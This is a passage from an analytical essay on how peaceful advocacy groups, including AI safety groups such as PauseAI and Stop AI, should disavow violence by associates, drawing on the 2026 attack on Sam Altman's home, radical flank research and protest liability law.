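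None of this implicates the group in the murder. Court dates are public, and charities accept money from strangers every day. But by using the word "contributor", Newman made a claim about donations that he should have checked first, and Sullenger's changed account made an innocent conversation look like something to hide. A narrower statement would have held up: "We did not know of any plan. He commented on our site. We are checking whether he gave us money or spoke to our staff."

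Newman's defence of the open blog was also weak. The blog's openness explained how Roeder could post there, but not why a comment calling for someone to stop a "Mengele" had stayed up. Newman could have said whether anyone moderated the site and what would change.

The rest of Newman's statement returned to the cause. He said the group worked "through peaceful, legal means" to bring abortionists to justice, and that there could be no justice without due process. That is a good argument against vigilantes, but it was awkward to make about Tiller, because a jury had acquitted him two months earlier of breaking Kansas abortion law and the group had rejected the verdict. Newman ended by calling abortion "the killing of innocent children". He believed that, and the murder did not oblige him to change his view, but readers looking for remorse found him describing abortion as Roeder would have.

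A jury convicted Roeder of first-degree murder in January 2010, and he is serving a life sentence.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The attack that police attribute to Daniel Moreno-Gama happened at about 4 a.m. on Friday 10 April 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* that a Molotov cocktail set fire to a gate at Altman's home and that police arrested Moreno-Gama at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. Nobody was hurt.

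The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) appeared the same day. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, expressed relief that nobody was hurt, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" and urged the authorities to hold whoever did it accountable. He did not mention the suspect, praise the institute's work or complain about critics. A group that knows nothing about an attacker can hardly do better than this, and it can publish such a statement within hours. The institute is also PauseAI's largest funder, and it would have been sensible to add a line acknowledging the grant once reporters linked the suspect to PauseAI's server.

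PauseAI had issued a public statement by 12 April, when The Decoder (2026) reported on it. The group wrote that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It wished Altman and his family safety, then made several factual claims about the suspect.

| PauseAI's claim | What supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| He joined the public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. | The server's records | Outsiders cannot check the count. |
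| None of the messages openly called for violence, and moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. | The moderators' review and their earlier warning | PauseAI did not publish or describe the ambiguous message. |
| He had no role, joined no campaigns, attended no events and received no support. | Holly Elmore separately said he got no further in onboarding | Someone can join a march or write to a politician without giving their name. |
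| PauseAI banned him after the attack. | The server's records | The ban says nothing about how well moderators had handled him before. |
| A moderator began deleting his messages, and others stopped it. | The admission embarrasses PauseAI, which had little reason to invent it | How many messages were lost, and whether copies survive |

The figures are the strongest part because investigators or the company could contradict a specific number like "34 messages", whereas Newman committed himself to nothing by saying "may have posted". Disclosing the warning was also wise, although it invited people to ask why moderators had not done more.

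PauseAI had less basis for claiming that he had never attended an event or taken part in a campaign. The group can search its volunteer list, but it cannot know the name of everyone at a march, and some local groups use their own chats. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* reports that his lawyer described him as someone who publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. Her description doesn't contradict PauseAI's claim, since he could have done that elsewhere. But if evidence emerged that he had once attended a rally, critics would treat the mistake as a lie. "We have found no record of him at any event" would have been safer and nearly as reassuring.

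The halted deletion could have done the most damage if someone else had revealed it. Deleting a suspect's posts just after an attack looks like destroying evidence, even when software does it routinely for every ban. PauseAI gave the innocent explanation but did not say how many messages had been deleted. It could have added that number, whether it had copies, whether it had contacted the police, and that it had changed its banning routine. Its promise to "continue to keep our community spaces moderated" did not include such a change.

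PauseAI also called the suspect "a lone individual", though its records could not establish that he acted alone. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report that police were trying to identify a young woman who had called the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might have helped him. The caller may have known nothing about the attack, but PauseAI had stated as fact something that detectives were still investigating two months later.

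About half of the statement argues for PauseAI's cause. The group repeated its usual argument for peaceful outlets and accused some commentators of using the attack to discredit AI safety. The critics' claims deserved an answer somewhere, but readers who came to learn about the suspect had to read the group's arguments too. PauseAI could have kept its grievance separate from its sympathy for the victim by publishing the condemnation and the facts on their own page and replying to critics a few days later.

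Stop AI responded on X on 14 April, four days after the attack. Goldman reported the group's account of a question the suspect had asked on its forum, along with its statement that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism" and had removed both founders, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, in 2025. The account of the forum exchange was specific, and Stop AI's firm answer to the suspect supported its claim that it enforces its nonviolence rule. But "always" was hard to reconcile with the group's own allegation that Kirchner had assaulted a colleague five months earlier. Naming the founders together also risked being unfair to Reichstadter, whose arrests were for peaceful civil disobedience. Stop AI could have given a reason for each departure.

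The attack also took organisers away from lawful work. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and landed to find that reporters wanted to ask about the firebombing instead. A deputy with a prepared condemnation could have answered the first calls. The deputy would also need to be careful about later events. Early that Sunday, police arrested two people after a shooting near Altman's home, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they had targeted the home. A group can condemn a shooting without guessing at the motive or accepting that it is connected to AI.

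Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, over Altman and a security guard. The district attorney said these carry from 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors have charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and damaging property by means of explosives, which carries up to 20. Maxwell reported in June that Moreno-Gama's lawyers were seeking mental health diversion, but they were not pursuing it by July. According to ABC7 San Francisco, he asked for the extension that moved his preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, to 19 August. Neither the state nor the federal charges had reached a jury by then, so PauseAI and Stop AI can condemn the attack without qualification but cannot treat his guilt as settled.

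### The case against disavowal

Many activists think public disavowals do more harm than good because they divide movements that need every ally. In 2012 the journalist Chris Hedges called the Occupy movement's masked "black bloc" protesters, some of whom broke windows, "the cancer in Occupy". The anthropologist David Graeber, who had helped to start the movement, replied that describing fellow protesters as a disease encourages others to assault them or hand them to the police. The dispute took up attention that Occupy could have given to banks.

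Graeber's criticism of the language was fair, since Hedges could have objected to breaking windows without comparing people to a tumour. But an ally who asks for silence about violence also divides the movement, by driving out people who joined believing it was peaceful. They tend to leave quietly, so organisers notice their departure less than they would a public row.

King wanted to oppose Black Power without casting out the people who supported it. In October 1966 Wilkins and several other civil rights leaders published an advertisement repudiating the doctrine. King declined to sign, although he said he agreed with the advertisement's principles, and newspapers then reported that he had endorsed it. His experience suggests that leaders who make this distinction have to explain it in their own words, because signing or not signing a joint statement doesn't convey it.

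Another objection is that answering an accusation lends it weight. A group that publicly denies involvement puts its name beside the attack in headlines, and may seem to accept responsibility for strangers. Critics rarely hold people responsible for their associates evenly. As Transformer recounted after the threat in November 2025, the philosopher Émile Torres had appeared on Stop AI's podcast and worn its T-shirt. Torres had also warned that year that nobody should be surprised if people worried about AI began talking about force. Blaming Torres for what Kirchner allegedly did would be absurd, and blaming everyone who has shared a server with an attacker would be equally so.

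The objection is persuasive when the only link is a shared opinion. Environmental charities aren't expected to comment when a stranger damages an oil pipeline, and a group that comments every time will teach reporters to keep asking. In April, however, reporters already had the suspect's posts from PauseAI's server. If PauseAI had kept quiet, others would have described the connection for it, including the commentators who were calling him a PauseAI activist. A workable rule is to issue a full statement if the attacker used the group's spaces, took part in its work or claimed its name, and otherwise to give a one-sentence condemnation to anyone who asks.

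A group can condemn an attack without retreating from its cause. Altman himself wrote on the day of the attack that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", while asking people to calm their rhetoric. King said in a March 1968 speech that it would be morally irresponsible to condemn riots without also condemning the conditions that led to them. That approach suits riots better than an attempted murder, after which readers are likely to hear any "but" as an excuse, so an AI group can wait until the following week to make its case again.

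The last objection is that disavowals prove little, because a group that secretly welcomed an attack would condemn it too. *You can't trust violence* described joining other advocates on the day of the attack in "again" denouncing violence, and repetition does weaken such statements. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of AI protest groups, was unmoved by the condemnations, believing that the groups' predictions of extinction do the damage whatever they say afterwards. Weiss-Blatt did concede to Goldman that Elmore had never advocated violence, a concession that PauseAI US earned by its conduct before April and could not have won with a statement after the attack.

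### What makes a disavowal credible

Groups condemn attacks, even though insincere groups can easily do the same, because silence hurts their credibility more than a condemnation helps it. Suppose a sceptical reader thinks a group is equally likely to be sincerely nonviolent or pretending, and that 99% of sincere groups and 90% of pretenders condemn an attack. A condemnation raises the reader's confidence that the group is sincere from 50% to only 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. Silence lowers it to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, because only 1% of sincere groups stay quiet, compared with 10% of pretenders.

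To raise a reader's confidence by more than two points, a group needs to do something that pretenders usually won't. If 60% of sincere groups have publicly enforced their nonviolence rule against one of their own leaders, and only 10% of pretenders have, then a reader who was 50% confident that a group is sincere should become about 86% confident on learning that it has done this. These percentages are invented, but an action should raise the reader's confidence more when pretenders are much less likely than sincere groups to take it.

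The most persuasive evidence therefore dates from before the attack, because a group cannot improvise a published rule, a moderation log or a past expulsion on the day. Stop AI benefited from having reported its own co-founder to the police in November 2025, and PauseAI from having warned the suspect when he was just one of many members of its server. Anti-abortion groups that had refused to work with Paul Hill before he killed anyone could cite that refusal afterwards.

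A disavowal is also more convincing when the group gives something up. The Humane Society offered reward money, and the NAACP made a larger sacrifice by suspending a popular branch president. PauseAI's admission about the deleted messages was somewhat embarrassing, which makes it more convincing than the claim that the group had "nothing to hide".

Readers also notice whether a group condemns violence consistently. If it denounces an attack on its own members within the hour but takes a week to denounce one on an opponent, readers can see which victims it cares about. They also compare its official statements with its everyday posts. If moderators leave up jokes about a victim while the spokesperson expresses sympathy, screenshots of the jokes will reach more people than the statement.

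Accuracy matters more than completeness in the first two days. The group should claim only what its records can show, and say when it will report again. It should condemn the act and leave the accused person's guilt to the courts, which is also kinder to someone who may be ill. A group whose server the suspect had used might write:

"Someone attacked the home of a company's chief executive last night. It was wrong, and we are relieved that nobody was hurt. The man police have arrested joined our public server in March 2025 and posted 12 messages. One of them seemed to excuse vandalism, and we warned him about it. We have found no record of him as a volunteer or at our events, but we are still asking our local groups. We have saved all his messages and offered them to the police. We will publish what else we learn, and any changes to our moderation, by 1 May. If you feel that violence is the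 only option left, please talk to our safety contact or a crisis line today."

A lawyer may want to remove the description of the message because it could matter at a trial. The group can then say it is withholding the details at the lawyer's request. The date is also a risk, because reporters who come back on 2 May and find nothing will have a second story to write. Someone has to put the date in a calendar and publish that day, even if there is little to add.

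## How radical groups affect support for moderate ones

Groups disown violence partly because they expect to lose support over it. But Black Lives Matter activists interviewed for *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention* saw the threat of riots as giving peaceful protest more force, and many regarded Malcolm X and Martin Luther King Jr. as complementary. One said that "a protest only works with the threat of a riot". If that is true, an organiser who condemns a violent ally gives up an advantage.

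The American sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect". Researchers have since looked for such effects, good and bad, in donations, elections, revolutions, experiments and opinion surveys, with mixed results.

### Contrast and contamination

Radicals can help moderates through contrast. Someone who has just read about activists throwing stones at cars may find a group with a petition more reasonable, and people tend to support activists who seem similar to them. Radicals can also hurt moderates through contamination, where the same reader associates the cause with violence and assumes that its supporters throw stones.

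A radical group's effect on support for moderates depends largely on whether the public sees the two as separate. Moderates can encourage contrast by publicly distancing themselves from radicals, while opponents can encourage contamination by describing both groups as a single movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) suggests that either side's efforts could change the result.

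Radicals may also affect moderate groups without changing anyone's opinion of those groups. Officials who fear a crisis may offer the moderates a deal, or they may crack down on everyone, and peaceful supporters may stay home because marches have become dangerous. A moderate group can therefore gain in the polls while fewer people attend its events.

A group may be called radical because it makes more sweeping demands than others, disrupts people's lives without violence, or hurts people and destroys property. Chenoweth and Schock, in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), argue that earlier researchers often mixed up these meanings. Haines, for instance, treated the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee as the most radical group in his study, although it had built its reputation on sit-ins. Stop AI demands more than PauseAI and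 blocks doors, but it forbids violence, so an organiser can learn little about its effects from findings about armed groups. Findings about road blockades are similarly little help in judging the effects of a firebombing.

### Donations, votes and revolutions

For a 1988 book, Haines studied how radical groups affected funding for moderate ones, using the outside income of seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He ranked them from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, the most radical. The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, the two most radical groups' income generally fell. Haines concluded that radicals had made white donors more willing to fund the moderates.

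The evidence for this is weaker than its influence suggests. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, pointed out that 46% of Haines's income figures were estimated or missing. The figures also excluded the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, who had abandoned nonviolence as a philosophy. And donors may have given more because the Birmingham marches put the whole movement on television, regardless of what they thought of its radicals.

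Haines also argued that Congress passed the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 during a crisis that made moderate demands look attractive. But most of the decade's large riots came later. Lyndon Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act five days before the Watts riot began in Los Angeles in August 1965. The disruption before these laws was mostly nonviolent, so they are better evidence for the effect of sit-ins than of riots.

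In *Agenda Seeding*, the political scientist Omar Wasow (2020) compared presidential votes in American counties near Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 with votes in counties that were not. The Democratic share rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests.

Riots are harder to study because the places where they happen may already be changing politically. Wasow got around this by using rainfall. People riot less in the rain, and rain in April 1968, after King's assassination, should not otherwise have affected how anyone voted that November. He estimated that violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, which probably decided the election for Richard Nixon.

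Public opinion changed in a similar way. About 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem in December 1962, and 48% did in mid-1963, after police had attacked peaceful marchers. By August 1967, during a summer of riots, about 41% named crime and disorder.

Wasow measured votes for parties, not support for moderate civil rights groups, so some people may have come to view the NAACP more favorably and still voted for Nixon. The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones and that racial politics has changed since. Enos and two colleagues had found that violent protest in Los Angeles led some voters to support more liberal education measures.

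Chenoweth and Schock studied 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns that tried to overthrow a government or win independence between 1900 and 2006. An armed group was active during 48 of them, and 22 of those (46%) succeeded, compared with 35 of the 58 (60%) without an armed group. A gap this large would appear about 14% of the time by chance alone, so it isn't firm evidence that armed groups harm campaigns. The success rate was lowest, at 41%, when the armed group had come out of the campaign. After adjusting for factors such as population and democracy, they found no reliable effect in either direction.

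The researchers did find that campaigns with an armed group alongside them drew about 50,000 people at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for the others, after accounting for the size of the country. Violence may have kept people away, or activists may have been more likely to take up arms when few people were marching. In four campaigns they studied closely, they thought armed groups had hurt the campaigns in Burma in 1988 and in South Africa in the 1950s, but had both helped and hurt those in the Philippines and in South Africa in the 1980s. They concluded that large nonviolent campaigns often succeed despite violent groups, "but seldom because of them".

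*A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015) used a related set of campaigns and linked radical flanks with more frequent and harsher repression, and with smaller crowds after that repression. In a later review, *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (2023), Chenoweth judged that organised armed violence appears to lower a peaceful movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed violence such as rioting are less clear.

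These findings, like Chenoweth and Stephan's, apply only partly to groups that want a new law. Researchers have hardly studied how a lone attacker, as opposed to an army or a riot, affects support for a peaceful group.

### Experiments with invented groups

Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,772 people in total. Each participant read about two invented groups in turn, and the description of the second, moderate group was the same for everyone in each experiment. In the animal rights experiment, the moderates held demonstrations with songs and speeches. Some participants read that the first group organised marches and teach-ins. Others read that it blocked traffic and poured slaughtered animals' blood over streets and meat lorries, and that some of its members advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, the radical version of the first group damaged fossil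 fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

Reading about the radical version made people somewhat more supportive of the moderates. In the climate experiment, average support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. The gain was small in both experiments, at about 0.14 standard deviations. With a gain of that size, a randomly chosen person who read about the radicals would be more supportive of the moderates than a randomly chosen person who read about the milder group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

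The researchers also varied the first group's demands, which were either to phase fossil fuels out of cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within a year. The more extreme demand did not increase support for the moderate group.

The radicals' tactics clearly reduced support for them. The tactics didn't help the wider cause either, as participants were no more willing to eat less meat or back climate policies. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design probably made people more likely to contrast the two groups, since they read about both within minutes. Outside an experiment, someone might hear about an attack months before encountering the peaceful group, and remember only that some activists had been violent.

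In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) tested how the contrast between a radical group and a moderate one affects support for each. In their first study, 485 British people read a made-up news story about two student groups protesting against cuts to green catering. The peaceful group held a demonstration and emailed students and staff. In some versions, the other group harassed people who ignored its petition, and its demonstration injured a security guard. Support for the peaceful group was half a standard deviation higher when the other group was violent. The comparison did not significantly reduce support for the violent group.

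The results were almost the reverse in the second study, in which 455 Americans read about opponents of fracking in Utah. Support for the peaceful group rose by 0.16 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. The violent group, which rioted and vandalised the mayor's house, had 0.54 standard deviations less support than when it was described alongside another violent group.

Participants who cared about the environment became more supportive of the peaceful group, while those who didn't care showed no change. But the difference between these two sets of participants could have been due to chance, so the study can't establish that those who cared react differently.

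Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found a gain of only 0.03. This is good evidence against an effect as large as 0.5 in that population, but it can't rule out the smaller effect that Simpson and colleagues found. With so few people, the true figure could lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. An 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.14 would require around 1,600 participants.

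*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes the largest experiment, a survey of 8,001 French adults, some of whom read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The researchers found no increase in support for a more moderate group. If they divided people evenly, about 1,600 read each version, enough to detect an effect of the size found in the American experiments.

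Researchers disagree about whether radical tactics harm the cause as well as the activists. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, reports three experiments in which people supported a cause less after reading about extreme tactics by animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protesters. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which blockades and spray paint alienated people from the activists, but the researchers found no sign that they reduced support for climate action. Opinions on a familiar issue like climate change may be harder to change than opinions on a new one. If so, a bad news story could change public opinion on AI policy more easily.

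### Just Stop Oil and Last Generation

The best field evidence that radical groups can increase support for moderate ones comes from Britain. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil supporters climbed onto gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. According to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

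The survey had no comparison group that had missed the protests, and the annual UN climate conference was going on at about the same time. The link with awareness of Just Stop Oil makes it less likely that the conference explains everything, but people who follow the news closely may have noticed both the conference and the protests. The Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive climate protest and so has an interest in this result, helps to fund Social Change Lab, the British research group that worked on the survey.

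The M25 protesters were disruptive but not violent. In a 2022 article for Waging Nonviolence, the survey's researchers left out violence because studies of it more often find a loss of support. Friends of the Earth's three-point gain is therefore not evidence that violent attacks help moderate groups.

In Germany, Last Generation's supporters glued themselves to roads, while Fridays for Future continued the school strikes and marches it was known for. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, showed 1,698 people one of three news reports about a climate protest in Berlin. Readers rated the activists' actions at 8.0 out of 11 when they stayed in a park and 5.9 when they blocked the street next to it. Support for the activists' demands and feelings about Fridays for Future stayed the same. The participants were more left-wing than the average German, and after months of coverage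 they may have already made up their minds about road blockades.

*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* covers real German news articles and the comments below them. After recent stories about the radical group Last Generation, the press became relatively more favourable to Fridays for Future, and so did left-leaning commenters. Right-leaning commenters became less favourable. The researchers found no lasting gains in support, even as coverage of the radicals accumulated. A moderate group might therefore use a brief rise in support to recruit people or get a meeting, but it can't expect the radicals to keep making it popular.

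Opinion surveys also don't measure some of the harms to moderate groups. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* notes that several countries have passed stricter protest laws in response to climate activism. These laws also apply to groups that never blocked a road, so Friends of the Earth could gain three points of support and still find it harder to hold its next demonstration.

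### Clinic violence and animal rights

There is little evidence on the anti-abortion movement. Nobody seems to have published a survey of support for the National Right to Life Committee, or a similar group, before and after a murder. Chenoweth and Schock cite 2005 work by the sociologist Deana Rohlinger, who found that moderate anti-abortion organisations could benefit from the harsher rhetoric of more rigid ones, but had to distance themselves when those groups used violence. Her findings about the organisations' experience are useful to organisers, but can't show how many supporters a moderate group loses because of a murder.

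David Gunn's murder in 1993 helped persuade Congress to pass the 1994 law on clinic entrances, which also restricted peaceful blockaders. Operation Rescue's mass blockades would probably have led to some legislation anyway, so the murder's added effect is unclear.

A member who believes that violence works may point out that attacks on clinics can prevent abortions directly. The economists Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer found in 2011 that clinic violence reduced abortion services in the places attacked, but the overall effect was much smaller because women travelled elsewhere. The reduction resulted from fear and closed clinics, and isn't evidence that the attacks made anyone more sympathetic to the movement.

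Research on how radical groups affect the animal rights movement consists mainly of experiments with invented groups. In one of Simpson and colleagues' two experiments, participants thought better of the moderate group, while in one of Feinberg and colleagues' three, they thought worse of the cause. These results are compatible, but nobody appears to have checked them against public opinion after a real attack. The Animal Liberation Front has carried out arson and break-ins for decades, and it is still unclear whether it has helped or hurt the Humane Society.

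Intimidation can make suppliers drop a company without winning over voters or legislators. In Britain, a campaign to close the animal testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences began in 1999, and some activists threatened and attacked people connected with the firm. Several banks and suppliers dropped the company, but it survived. Several campaign leaders went to prison, and in 2005 Parliament created new offences to protect animal research.

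### A possible radical flank against AI

No published study appears to have tested how disruptive or violent opposition to AI affects groups such as PauseAI. Social Change Lab's research on AI has mostly compared messages. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a March 2026 experiment in which the group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. Transformer mentions another of the group's findings, that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

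These results matter for radical flanks because whether a group looks moderate depends on which groups it is compared with. PauseAI looks moderate beside people who chain themselves to doors, but its talk of human extinction may make it look radical beside a union worried about jobs or parents who oppose a data centre near their school. PauseAI's message might then make those groups look sensible, or it might make officials suspect that everyone who objects to a data centre believes AI will cause human extinction.

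In a November 2025 interview with Transformer, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab said that AI campaigners could learn from the climate movement's "strategic and tactical diversity". Some climate groups tried to change how the public thought, while others campaigned for specific measures. Neither approach requires violence, so when someone tells an organiser "we need a diversity of tactics", it is worth asking which tactics they mean.

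In September 2026, vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and left graffiti including the words "burn the data centers", according to Wilkins (2026) in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*. They also damaged a nearby AI company's building. Police thought that about ten people had taken part. Officers questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene and released her without conditions.

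Wilkins does not name a group responsible for the damage. The vandals may have feared extinction, hated the industry for other reasons, or belonged to one of the anarchist networks that have long opposed technology. Attacking Mila did not help AI safety campaigners, since its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of AI.

The article also shows how easily moderate protesters become associated with radical ones. Wilkins moves directly from the broken windows to the scores of people US police have arrested for protesting or defying officials at local meetings, often about data centres, and treats both as signs of the same public anger. But a resident who refused to stop talking at a council meeting has very little in common with someone who smashes windows at night. Participants in Simpson and colleagues' experiments could easily tell the groups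 apart because they had just read a paragraph on each. Most newspaper readers know much less about AI protest groups, and may remember only that "anti-AI activists" attacked a laboratory.

Contrast with radicals is even less likely to help moderate groups when the radicals threaten AI company staff. The experiments measured the opinions of people who had nothing to fear from the radicals, but groups such as PauseAI also want to persuade engineers, executives and the officials who meet them, all of whom are possible targets. An employee who left work without a badge during the OpenAI lockdown of November 2025 had no particular reason to feel safe around the next protester. After an attack like the one on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, a company may decide not to meet any protesters.

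An AI campaign group could study this itself. It could recruit about 1,600 people, give half a short factual account of a sit-in at an AI company and the other half an account of a lawful march by the same protesters, and then ask everyone how much they support a separate, law-abiding group. Asking again a month later would make the test fairer. The survey should also ask about support for AI regulation, because making the group more popular would do little good if fewer people wanted regulation.

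### Does a positive effect justify tolerating violence?

The argument for tolerating a violent flank is roughly that violence makes moderates look reasonable, officials would rather deal with reasonable people, and so moderates should at least keep quiet about the violence. Each step needs separate evidence.

| Step in the argument | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Radicals make a moderate group more popular. | Sometimes, by a small amount. The largest experiment found no gain. |
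| Violence does this as well as disruption does. | Some invented violent groups helped moderates. No experiment here described an attempted murder, and the British survey covered only nonviolent protest. |
| The gain lasts. | In Germany it faded. |
| The cause gains too. | Views on policy stayed the same in some experiments and became less favourable in the French one. Riots in 1968 moved white voters to the opposing party. |
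| Officials give the moderates what they want. | Nonviolent campaigns with an armed group alongside them were no more likely to win. |

The argument is most plausible at its last step, in some civil conflicts. Some researchers think that terrorism by a fringe can give a government more reason to make concessions to moderate leaders, provided those leaders can credibly prevent further escalation. A large, disciplined movement might be able to do that, but an open group with an anonymous chat server can't promise to restrain people whose names it doesn't know. Its leaders would also be making a threat themselves if they told a minister to negotiate or face more attacks.

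Keeping quiet would also weaken the contrast the argument depends on, because moderates gain only if people see them as different from the radicals. The easiest way to show that difference is to condemn the violence. Leaders who condemn it in public but welcome it in private would have to keep that secret in a movement where anyone can take a screenshot.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack raises support for a peaceful group by three points among people who think the attacker had nothing to do with it, and lowers support by ten points among people who think he belonged to it. The group then loses support overall if more than 3 ÷ (3 + 10), or about 23%, of the public thinks he belonged. If he had posted on the group's server, reporters would link him to the group for everyone. A group with a closed membership might stay below 23%, but PauseAI and Stop AI could not have expected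 to in April.

Even a large and lasting gain would not make the violence acceptable, because the person attacked pays for it and never agreed to. Telling members that attacks help the cause could also encourage one of them. A moderator who finds this argument on the server can answer it:

"A few experiments found that peaceful groups look slightly better next to aggressive ones. Others found no effect, and none of them tested an attack like the one you're describing. Even if it worked, we wouldn't want support that came from someone getting hurt. What makes you think our own work isn't enough?"

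A lawful group has little reason to assume that another group's sit-ins are ruining its reputation, since most of the research found that a nonviolent radical flank either had no effect on support for moderates or slightly increased it. Organisers therefore have more freedom in how they treat such a flank. They may still refuse to help with sit-ins, for instance because the French results suggest that blockades could reduce support for the policy they want.

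## Protecting members from prosecution, infiltration and harassment

A peaceful group that keeps its distance from radical allies can still end up in court over something one of its own members did. American judges have mostly considered what each person did or intended. But in several cases the evidence came from a group's own website, speeches or computers, so members' legal safety depends partly on habits they form long before anyone sues or prosecutes them.

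### When a group answers for its members

The leading American case began in 1966 in Claiborne County, Mississippi, where several hundred Black residents voted at a meeting of the local NAACP branch to boycott white merchants. Most people joined willingly, but a few attacked neighbours who kept shopping, for instance by firing birdshot at two houses. Charles Evers, the NAACP's field secretary in the state, later told a crowd that anyone caught in a "racist" store would get a broken neck. The merchants sued in 1969, and a state judge held 130 defendants liable for about $1.25 million. The judge included the national NAACP because it had never repudiated what Evers did.

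In *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Claiborne Hardware Co* (1982), the US Supreme Court threw out the award. It held that people are not liable for violence merely because they belong to a group in which others commit it. For membership to make someone liable, a court must find that the group itself had unlawful aims and that the individual specifically intended to further them. The merchants could recover only the losses that unlawful acts had caused. Evers's speeches did not make him liable, because hardly any violence had closely followed them and no other evidence suggested that he had authorised any.

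Some details of the case matter to anyone who runs an open chat server. The branch's secretary testified that people at meetings had said boycott-breakers would be "dealt with". The Court refused to base a large damages award on remarks that unnamed people had made at some point over seven years. It also noted that the county sheriff, who knew what went on at the meetings, had not mentioned any talk of crime there. It helped the members' defence that an unfriendly official could follow their meetings.

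An organisation is liable for what its agents do within their actual or apparent authority, and for conduct that it knows about and specifically approves. Someone with an organiser's badge on a server may well appear to speak for the group, so the group should remove the badge the day that person leaves the role. Organisers should also be careful about how they react to posts, because a cheerful emoji under a report of vandalism could look like approval. In the NAACP's case, paying for members' bail and lawyers did not count as approval, because the NAACP regularly gave such help to Black people who could not afford it.

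The US Supreme Court has said that nobody has a legal duty to repudiate another person's acts unless they would otherwise be liable for them. Silence alone therefore will not make an American group liable for a stranger's attack, and the group condemns the attack to keep the public's trust.

The NAACP took nearly 13 years to win its case, and plaintiffs have since found other ways to sue protesters. After an unidentified person injured a police officer at a 2016 demonstration in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, a federal appeals court let the officer sue the organiser DeRay Mckesson for negligence, reasoning that he should have expected violence when he led people onto a highway. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, but a trial judge ruled for him in 2024. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay more than $660 million over protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline.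 Greenpeace says Indigenous people led the protests. The judge later cut the sum by nearly half.

A small group could go bankrupt just defending itself against such a claim. It can look in advance for a lawyer who takes protest cases for free, and ask about insurance for its events. Registering as a nonprofit corporation usually protects volunteers' savings from the group's debts, but not from claims over what they did themselves.

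### Websites that name opponents

The American Coalition of Life Activists, which broke away from Operation Rescue, lost its case over material that contained no explicit threat. Its posters named doctors, called them "GUILTY" and gave their home addresses. A website called the Nuremberg Files, which carried the group's name, listed about 200 people as abortionists. The site greyed out the names of the wounded and struck through the names of the dead. Three doctors had been murdered after similar posters named them. The day after the group released one of its posters, the FBI advised the doctors on it to wear bulletproof vests.

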